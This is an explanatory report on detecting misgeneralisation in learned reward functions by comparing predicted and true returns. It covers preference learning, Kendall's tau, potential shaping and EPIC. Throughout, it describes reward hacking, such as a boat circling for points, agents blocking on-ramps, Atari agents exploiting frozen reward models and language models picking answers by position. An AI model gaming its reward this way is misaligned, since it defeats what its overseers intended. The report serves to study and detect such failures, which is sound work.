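# Detecting Misgeneralisation in Learned Reward Functions by Comparing Predicted and True Returns

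## What is a learned reward function, and when does it misgeneralise?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers and so defines the task. For many tasks nobody can write that rule down well, so engineers fit one to human judgements of the agent's behaviour. This fitted rule is called a learned reward function, or reward model. It can agree with nearly all the judgements it was fitted to and still give high reward to behaviour that nobody wanted. This error is called reward misgeneralisation, and it typically occurs in situations that the judgements did not cover.

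### A maze with food and lava

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used a small maze, FoodLava, that is simple enough to show all the parts. A round sprite moves about a square floor ten units wide, with two walls in its way. The *state* is the sprite's position, a horizontal coordinate x and a vertical coordinate y. An *action* is a choice of horizontal and vertical velocity. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Every run starts at a random position and lasts 200 steps, and the record of its states and actions is a *trajectory*. The true reward has three cases:

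$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } x\ge 8 \text{ and } y\ge 8 \text{ (food)}\\ -1 & \text{if } x\le 3 \text{ (lava)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, $G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)$. A sprite that takes 10 steps to escape the lava and 40 to cross the maze, then spends the remaining 150 on the food, earns a return of 140. If it stops just short of the food instead, its return is −10.

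### Learning the reward from comparisons

Most practical tasks have no such three-line rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. In the paper's method, on which most later work builds, a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function from these choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the network's output. The policy's new behaviour then supplies new clips to compare. With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks.

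Fitting a reward to choices requires an assumption about how the choices depend on reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. In the form that Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, give it, the probability that a judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is a logistic function of the difference in their returns:

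$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\hat G(A)-\hat G(B)]/\beta\big)}$$

Here $\hat G$ is the predicted return, the sum of the learned reward along the trajectory, and β is a positive number that sets how noisy the judge is. With β = 1, equal returns give a probability of one half, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points estimates who will win. Training then adjusts the learned reward to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

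$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log P(\text{preferred}\succ\text{rejected})$$

If the model predicts a return 2 higher for one trajectory than for the other, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss when the judge preferred that trajectory and 2.13 when the judge preferred the other.

The method has changed little. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) starts from the same formula and an equivalent loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents Bradley–Terry as the canonical reward model for language models, with two answers to a prompt compared instead of two trajectories. Bewley and Lecue instead used an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, and noted that the two models often behave similarly in practice.

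The formula uses only differences between returns, so adding 5 to every predicted return changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A predicted return of 30 therefore means nothing by itself, and we can't call it too high until we put predicted and true returns on a common scale.

More seriously, each label applies to a whole trajectory and never to a single step. When a sprite moves through the upper part of the maze, reaches the food and wins the comparison, the label does not show which part of the trajectory led to the preference. Many reward functions can fit the same labels, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this can be true even with unlimited data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also points out that the loss measures how well the learned reward ranks trajectories,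 although the reward's purpose is to train an agent.

### Why experimenters use oracles

In many experiments, a program called an oracle judges the comparisons instead of a person. The experimenter chooses a task with a known reward function and hides that function from the learner, but the oracle uses it to answer. The oracle in FoodLava added up the true reward along each trajectory and returned 0.9 for the first if its sum was higher, 0.1 if it was lower, and 0.5 for a tie. The values are 0.9 and 0.1 rather than 1 and 0 to allow for a judge who errs one time in ten.

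Bewley and colleagues give reasons for using an oracle instead of human judges. Human labels are expensive, and an oracle lets experimenters compare many methods under the same conditions. Experimenters also know the true reward, so they can compute the true return of any trajectory and measure how far the learned reward departs from it, which is usually impossible with human judges.

How well oracle results carry over to people is less certain. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly rational judge is unrealistic, so they also tried oracles that made random errors and oracles that gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory. Performance held up until the error rate reached about 20%. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient, except in one task where people did better. In FoodLava,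 however, oracle labels produced a reward that trained a nearly optimal agent, while 620 labels from 62 people, using the same pool of trajectories, produced one that did not get the sprite to the food. The comparison is imperfect because pairs were chosen at random for the survey and adaptively for the oracle run, but a good result with an oracle still does not guarantee one with people.

### Forms of reward error

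*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term reward misgeneralisation for reward models that are poor proxies even when every training label is correct. It occurs when a learned reward fits the trajectories it was trained on but differs from the true reward elsewhere in a way that matters. The difference can appear in whole trajectories or in particular regions of the state space.

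**Overprediction of trajectories.** On a common scale, the predicted return of some trajectory is higher than its true return. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap for a single state and action as

$$\Delta(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned reward. Summed along a trajectory, these gaps give the error in its return. The sum can conceal a lot: a reward that is 1 too high on twenty steps and 1 too low on twenty others predicts the return exactly. Underprediction is an error too, but the two have different consequences when the policy and the reward learn together. Training pulls the policy towards whatever the learned reward overrates, so that behaviour keeps turning up in new comparisons, where a judge can mark it down. Underrated behaviour tends to disappear from the data, and then no one gets the chance to correct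 its score.

**Misplaced reward** occurs when the learned reward is high in a region where the true reward is not. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to feed a patient with a spoon. Almost all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. Both quantities fall as the spoon approaches from the front. Past the mouth, the distance grows but the signed difference keeps falling, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head earned a higher learned reward than feeding.

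The learned reward in Bewley and Lecue's driving task failed in a similar way. Successful cars had often turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle, and the learned reward was higher when the car faced away from the goal. Both are cases of causal confusion, in which the learned reward favours a feature that accompanies good behaviour but doesn't make it good.

In two examples from FoodLava, the high-reward region was in the right place but too large. With oracle labels, it surrounded the food but reached too far vertically, and some of the trained agents stopped just below the food. With the labels from the survey, positive reward covered the entire upper third of the maze, so the sprite got through most of the maze and then had no incentive to go further. Bewley and Lecue suspect this happened because most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, and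 their algorithm spread the credit for a preferred trajectory evenly over its steps.

Suppose the learned reward is +1 throughout the upper third. A sprite that stays there for 150 steps, outside the food, has a predicted return of 150 and a true return of 0. An error about where the reward applies therefore causes overprediction for any trajectory that lingers in the wrong place. Few comparisons would reveal this error, because trajectories that end on the food still beat those that end in the lava. Only a pair in which one sprite enters the food and the other stops short of it would reveal it. For the feeding robot, the missing data are from behind the patient's head. Identifying the error is useful in practice because different errors require different data. Bewley and Lecue could see their error because they had learned the reward as a decision tree, whose regions can be drawn on a map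 of the maze.

### Failures that look similar

A reward function can be wrong even when it is hand-written rather than learned. The usual example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) revisits. The game gives points for hitting pylons along the course, and an agent trained on the score circled in a lagoon, hitting the pylons as they reappeared. It outscored any boat that finished the race normally. The mistake was using the score as a stand-in for winning.

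An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether its reward is at fault. In a small grid world, *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) changed the reward for falling into a pit to +20, and the agent headed for the pit in all ten training runs, which was optimal under that reward. A pit reward of +5 also produced agents that headed for the pit. This was not optimal at that value, and they did it because they had not trained enough.

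Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores highly on a flawed reward function but performs poorly by the true reward, whether a person wrote the flawed function or an algorithm learned it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where they call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, so the pair is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally never reverses the true order in this example.

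Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of safety is rare. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable, so checking for hackability is a poor way to detect errors that matter. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related objection that we cannot tell from hackability whether the policy that training produces will do well or badly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses the term differently, applying it whenever the learned reward far exceeds the true one for some state and action, which is closer to what this report calls misplaced reward.

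In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct but the policy learns a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters placed it at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The agent was still as skilled at the game, but it had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

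Goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to remain skilled in the new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore excludes agents that merely break down, such as one that got stuck when its view was turned upside down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain the concept, but the effect also occurs outside games. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), language models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to choose by position.

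It is hard to predict which unintended goal an agent will learn. When Langosco and colleagues made a maze agent choose between an object that matched its training goal in colour and one that matched in shape, it chose the colour match 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects and found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. They also found that goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

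Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training shows whether the reward function or the policy is at fault. The boat in the lagoon and the robot arm that moves a spoon behind a patient's head both score very well on that reward, while the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores badly. Training on more varied levels helps the CoinRun agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also helps to concentrate training on levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return, but neither measure corrects a wrong reward function.

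*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the reward function and the policy can both be faulty at once. An agent trained on a faulty learned reward may fail to pursue even that reward once its surroundings change. The true return will be low whichever is at fault, so it can't distinguish between them on its own. A high predicted return for the same trajectory suggests that the reward function is at fault, and a low one suggests that the policy is.

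## How are predicted and true returns compared across trajectories?

Experimenters who know the true reward can check a learned reward by computing the true and predicted returns of many trajectories and plotting one against the other. If the learned reward is sound, trajectories with a higher true return also have a higher predicted return, and any that break this pattern are worth examining.

### The procedure

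1. Choose the trajectories, preferably all of the same length.
2. For each one, add up the true reward and, separately, the learned reward.
3. Put the predicted returns on the scale of the true ones. A simple way is to multiply them all by one positive number and add a constant, choosing both to fit trajectories on which the learned reward is probably right.
4. Plot each trajectory as a point, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its predicted return on the vertical axis.
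5. Measure how well the two rankings agree, then find the largest overpredictions and watch those trajectories.

A constant added to the reward at every step changes a trajectory's return in proportion to its length. An extra 1 per step adds 200 to the return of every 200-step trajectory, which leaves their order unchanged, but it adds only 50 to the return of a 50-step trajectory. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine this constant. In a task where the agent can end a run early, the constant affects whether a longer run has a higher return than a shorter one, so trajectories of different lengths need a separate check.

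### A worked example

Suppose trajectories A to D come from the data used to train a learned reward, and E comes from a policy later optimised on that reward.

| Trajectory | True return | Predicted return | Rescaled prediction | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 6 | 12 | 11 |

For trajectories A to D, the true return is exactly twice the predicted return. Doubling E's predicted return of 6 gives 12, which is 11 above its true return of 1.

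The usual measure of agreement between the rankings is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938. It takes every pair of trajectories and checks whether both returns put the same one ahead. With $N_c$ pairs in agreement, $N_d$ pairs in disagreement, n trajectories and no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{N_c-N_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Trajectories A to D form six pairs, and predicted and true returns order all six the same way, so tau is 1. Adding E creates four more pairs, and in each one E has the higher predicted return but the lower true return. Tau falls to (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, with 60% of the pairs still in agreement.

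Ties are common when the true reward is rare. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a version called tau-b that allows for them:

$$\tau_b=\frac{N_c-N_d}{\sqrt{(N_c+N_d+T_{\hat G})(N_c+N_d+T_G)}}$$

Here $T_{\hat G}$ counts the pairs that tie only in predicted return and $T_G$ those that tie only in true return. If the learned reward gave C and D the same predicted return, tau-b on A to D would be 5/√30, or about 0.91. Muslimani and colleagues designed their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, mainly to compare a reward function with a person's ranking, but it can also compare two reward functions.

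Tau doesn't measure the size of an error, so it would still be 0.2 if E's predicted return were 6,000. It also gives every pair the same weight. If 100 trajectories were in perfect order and we added one that behaved like E, 100 of the 5,050 pairs would disagree and tau would still be 0.96, even though the next policy may learn to behave like the added trajectory. The procedure therefore includes a search for the largest overpredictions.

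Rescaling can also hide an error. An ordinary least-squares line through all five points is almost flat because E pulls down one end. This shrinks E's overprediction to about 3 and makes D, the best trajectory, seem underpredicted by about 4. Stretching the predictions to cover the same range as the true returns gives E an overprediction of 7. The figure of 11 also has a weakness, because it relies on extending the line fitted to A to D beyond their highest predicted return. E has the lowest true return of the five, and its return is clearly overpredicted on all of these scales.

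### Reading the plot

A tight, straight, rising line means that the learned reward matches the true one on these trajectories, apart from scale and a constant. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used this as its standard of perfect alignment. A rising curve also gives a tau of 1, but the learned reward behind it can mislead an agent whose actions have uncertain results. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car's return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten averages 4, which beats staying parked. A learned reward that puts the crash at −100 and gets the rest right would still rank the three trajectories correctly, but the same policy would average −1, which is worse than staying parked.

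A flat top appears when predicted returns rise with true returns at first and then level off. The learned reward separates bad behaviour from decent behaviour but not decent from good, so it gives the agent little incentive to improve past that point. The FoodLava reward learned from survey labels had this fault, since it rewarded a sprite for staying anywhere in the upper third of the maze, with or without food. Preference labels make the fault likely because they don't record how much better one trajectory is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as one between 10 and 100. The learner can discover the difference only from pairs that include a reward in between.

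When a plot of predicted against true return is a noisy cloud, the two are only weakly related. The labels may have been too few or too inconsistent, or the learned reward may depend on the wrong features. But a cloud can also appear when all the trajectories are about equally good, because small prediction errors then outweigh the small differences in true return. Adding some much better and much worse trajectories shows whether the cloud comes from a poor learned reward or from the narrow range of true returns.

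The most worrying pattern is a cluster in the upper left, where predicted return is high and true return is low. Policy optimisation selects for high predicted return, so it will tend to move the agent towards this behaviour. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) automates a crude version of this check for rewards designed by a language model. After a short training run, a rule raises a warning if the average reward is above 0.5 and the agent completes the task less than 20% of the time. The rule produces false alarms in some environments, and the paper treats it as a heuristic rather than proof of reward hacking.

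A good overall score can hide such a cluster. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that watches a robot trying to open the middle one of several drawers. The model scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to chance. Most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise, so they kept the overall figure high.

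### Trajectories better than the training data

People who train an agent on a learned reward usually hope the agent will do better than the behaviour in the training data. The plot of predicted against true returns can test whether the reward would predict higher returns for that better behaviour. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) ran this test on T-REX, a method that learns a reward from a few poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

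For three simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved its policy at regular intervals and recorded a 1,000-step trajectory from each saved policy. In the hardest setting, the learner received only the worst nine trajectories, or the worst twelve for a four-legged robot called Ant. The plots show these demonstrations together with trajectories the learner had not seen, some far better than the best demonstration. The researchers rescaled the predicted returns to match the true ones and drew a line that was solid over the range of the demonstrations and dashed beyond it.

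For the HalfCheetah and Hopper robots, predicted and true returns were strongly correlated well into the dashed part. Policies trained on these rewards travelled 46.9 units in HalfCheetah, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration, and 15.1 in Hopper, compared with 3.7. Training on Hopper's true reward gave 15.9, only slightly more. The correlation was weaker for Ant. Its policy still beat the demonstrations in the hardest setting, but with 40 better demonstrations it travelled only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

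The same comparison in eight Atari games gave a less tidy result. The scores below are true game scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Policy trained on the learned reward | Predicted against true returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | close fit |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | close fit |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | close fit |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | close fit |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | close fit |
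| Pong | −6 | −2 | weaker |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | weaker |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | weaker |

In all five games with a close fit between predicted and true returns, the policy beat the best demonstration. A weaker fit did not reliably predict how well the policy would do. The learned reward for Pong favoured long games without a clear win or loss, and the policy still lost, though by less than the best demonstration had. In Hero the policy scored nothing. In Q*bert it scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration because it found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, so a plot of returns from more ordinary play was unlikely to reveal it.

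These plots show whether a learned reward assigns higher returns to better play, but they give much less information about whether it also assigns too high a return to some kind of bad play. If the final Hero policy did what it was trained to do, its trajectories would lie in the upper left, with a high predicted return and a true score of zero.

### How the choice of trajectories limits what the plot can show

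Comparing returns on trajectories from the training data shows whether the learning algorithm fitted that data, but it cannot reveal errors about behaviour the data left out. In the worked example, a plot of predicted against true returns for A to D would have shown a perfect fit.

Random behaviour is easy to collect and can expose a learned reward function that rewards aimless activity, but it seldom gets far. Ibarz and colleagues found that in two exploration-heavy games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from preference labels without human demonstrations to lead them into new parts of the game. In such games, comparing returns on random play would not test the reward function on most of the states that a good player visits. Replacing a growing share of a good policy's actions with random ones is one way to produce behaviour between random and skilled.

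The optimised policy is the hardest test, because training has pushed it towards behaviour that earns a high learned reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show in *Correlated Proxies* how much this can change the result. They took five tasks, each with a true reward and an imperfect substitute. In four tasks the substitute was hand-written. In the fifth, which involved a language model, the substitute was a small learned reward model and a larger one served as the true reward. For each task they plotted both rewards for states and actions from an ordinary base policy, then for those from a policy optimised on the substitute.

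The substitute and true rewards were correlated in all five tasks under the base policy. Under the optimised policy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's level in every task. In a traffic simulation, the substitute reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward was based on total commuting time. With ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter journeys. The optimised policy instead had its cars block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely while the cars behind them waited. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. In the language-model task, it fell from 16.4 to 9.2. The reward functions were the same under both policies, so the change in correlation came entirely from the difference in behaviour.

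Recent evaluations still often omit this behaviour. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) computes Kendall's tau on 500 trajectories from successive stages of a policy trained on the true reward. These trajectories cover a wide range of skill, but training on the true reward does not steer the policy towards states where the learned reward is too high.

A high tau on trajectories from training does not guarantee a better policy either. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and compares it with four older methods using both the scatter plot and a tau-based score. In two of the three scored tasks, R4 had the best tau and the highest final return. In the third, where a simulated cheetah has to run, R4 had a tau of only 0.60,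 while three of the older methods had values between 0.81 and 0.88. Yet R4's policy earned a true return of 748, against 464 to 502 for those three.

One possible reason is that tau counts a mistake in ranking two clumsy early attempts as heavily as one in ranking two fast runs, although the second kind probably matters more for the final policy. Another is that the trajectories came from training, so methods that produced different behaviour were probably scored on different sets. To compare reward functions fairly, we need to score them all on one shared set that includes trajectories from each optimised policy.

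### Human and synthetic labels in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted and true returns in two ways. They used a scatter plot for a policy that trained while labels were still arriving, and they tracked both returns over time for an agent that trained on a fixed reward. Their agents played nine Atari games without access to the score. Each agent began by imitating human demonstrations, then trained on a reward learned from comparisons of 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds). The full schedule had 6,800 labels. In most experiments an oracle supplied them from the game's own reward, and in others human contractors did.

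When an agent in such an experiment plays badly, the reward model may not fit its labels, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, the labeller may also make mistakes or want something other than a high score. To separate these causes, Ibarz and colleagues took the policy and reward model from a successful run, held both fixed, and plotted learned against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps.

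With oracle labels, plotting predicted against true returns gave a reasonably straight line for most games, especially over 1,000 steps, so a badly fitted reward model was usually not the problem. The plot can be more informative than the training loss. In Enduro, a racing game, the loss was more than four times its lowest possible value because the oracle distinguished clips that differed by a single point and the reward model did not. But the model had learned to predict lower reward for crashes, its predictions followed the score closely, and the agent played well.

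Human labels gave mixed results. In Enduro, they worked about as well as the oracle's labels. In Q*bert, where the player colours tiles by jumping on them, the reward learned from human labels did not distinguish between colouring one tile and two over 25 steps, but it matched the score well over 1,000 steps. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward did not match the score. Annotators in Montezuma's Revenge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more learned reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

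When the labels come from people, points off the line therefore partly reflect differences between what the annotators wanted and the game's reward, which is on the horizontal axis. Labelling mistakes mattered less. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and when they gave the oracle similar error rates, only Montezuma's Revenge showed a large drop in performance.

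For the second test, they froze reward models from the most successful oracle runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Training curves show that the average predicted return kept rising while the average true return collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the learned reward.

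The scatter plot showed good alignment despite these loopholes. Its points came from a policy trained alongside the reward model, so new comparisons could correct an error when the policy began to exploit it. An agent trained on a frozen reward model gets no such corrections. Even with continuing feedback, the true score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted return rose, particularly when the labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen models. The curves also show when the two returns begin to diverge, and trajectories recorded just after that point are good candidates for the upper left of a scatter plot.

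### Looking inside a trajectory

Results from the frozen reward models suggest that accurate returns can hide errors in the timing of rewards. Predicted returns matched true returns less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and Ibarz and colleagues blame this for the loopholes in games where an agent can exploit badly timed rewards. Suppose a learned reward gives 1 point when the agent comes close to a key, instead of when it picks the key up. A trajectory that approaches the key once and picks it up still has the correct return, because the early point makes up for the missing one. But an agent can collect the point as often as it likes by repeatedly approaching the key and backing away.

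Reward errors that cancel in the return can affect training even if nobody exploits them. In *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training agents that act on images, the reward for a step is the change in an estimate of progress. If the estimate after step 5 is 0.3 too high, the reward for step 5 is 0.3 too high and the reward for step 6 is 0.3 too low. The return does not change, but training can give both actions the wrong weight.

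Comparing the two rewards at each step, on the same scale as the returns, is therefore also useful. In the worked example, this means doubling the learned reward at each step before subtracting the true reward. In a plot of this gap against time, the badly timed key would appear as a spike above zero followed by one below. Such a gap is not always an error, because some forms of reward shaping give reward early and take it back if the agent retreats, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

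A few steps may account for most of the gap between predicted and true returns. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) found this for world models, which are networks that predict how a game will continue. The models' predicted returns were often wrong, so Liu and Tang replaced a few predicted steps at a time with real ones and measured how much the error shrank. Replacing the steps around a reward or the end of an episode typically removed 70% of the error, while replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%. The error came from the predicted frames rather than a learned reward, but the result suggests starting with the steps where true reward arrives. Checking only those steps would have missed most of the error of one model in the game Boxing, which predicted an average return of 6.67 when the true figure was 2.31. Replacing the reward steps removed only 12% of that error,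 while replacing all the others removed 72%.

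## Which differences between two reward functions are harmless?

A learned reward can differ from the true one at every step and still train the same policy. For example, a task might have three states in a row, A, B and C, with the agent starting at A and the run ending at C. The true reward is 0 for the step from A to B and 1 for the step from B to C, while the learned reward is 0.5 for each step. The rewards differ at both steps, but both returns are 1.

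The disagreement can be harmless or harmful, depending on moves that this trajectory does not contain. Suppose the agent can also step back from B to A, for a true reward of 0. If the learned reward for stepping back is −0.5, a round trip between A and B earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to make one. If the learned reward for stepping back is 0, every round trip earns 0.5, and an agent with enough time will move back and forth between A and B instead of finishing. Returns on the direct route are the same in both cases, so plotting them can't distinguish the harmless reward function from the harmful one.

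### Scaling, constants and potentials

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is always harmless. It multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless when all runs have the same length, but when the agent can end a run, a positive constant rewards it for staying. Suppose reaching an exit earns 10 and ends the run, which otherwise stops after 200 steps. An agent that leaves after 20 steps earns 10, and one that never leaves earns 0. With an extra 0.1 per step, leaving earns 12 and staying earns 20. A negative constant favours shorter runs and can make an early crash worthwhile.

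The third harmless change, potential shaping, comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which weights a reward t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With no discounting (γ = 1), the potential that turns the chain's true reward into the learned one is Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(C) = 0. It adds 0.5 to the step from A to B and subtracts 0.5 from the step from B to C. It also gives −0.5 for stepping back from B to A, as in the harmless version.

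Shaping works because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Each state's potential enters once on arrival and leaves once on departure, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the sum of the added rewards is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent takes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this as the only requirement on the potential in tasks with finite runs. Without it, an agent could earn extra reward by falling into a lava pit with a potential of 5. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless we know more about the environment.

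The −Φ(s₀) that remains can distort a plot of predicted against true returns. When runs start in different states, shaping shifts their returns by different amounts, so even a learned reward that differs from the true one only by shaping can produce a noisy scatter plot. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, showed this for a point that moves along a line from random starting positions. They converted the correlation between returns into a distance from 0 to 1, which was 0.56 for two equivalent rewards. It is safer to compare trajectories that share a starting state.

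One more change is harmless only while the environment's transition probabilities stay the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so replacing one pair with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It also allows any reward for transitions that cannot happen. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a proof that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

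All of this concerns the ranking of policies, and training may not find the best one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents in small mazes where one wrong step into lava ends the run. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal gave no clear gain in learning speed and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. This potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it must also be 0 in the lava. Halfway along, a step into the lava therefore adds about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal adds about 0.12. The total added over a whole run is the same either way, so dying is never the best policy, but the larger immediate reward steers an agent that still acts almost at random towards the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained 20 agents with a bonus that rewarded progress without penalising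 retreat, like the harmful version of the chain, and none of them learned the task.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores harmless differences and needs no policy training. Training a policy is slow, and the policy can earn a high true return even when the learned reward is wrong. If a person prefers state A to B and B to C, a learned reward that swaps B and C still sends the agent to A. But if A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

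Their measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has three steps.

1. Convert both rewards to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The middle term in the brackets is the average reward for leaving s. Shaping lowers that average by Φ(s), so subtracting the average cancels the −Φ(s) in the reward. The first term does the same for s′, and the last term removes any constant.

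2. Choose a coverage distribution, a collection of transitions such as those of an agent that acts at random, and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over it. Correlation ignores positive scaling.

3. Convert the correlation to a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

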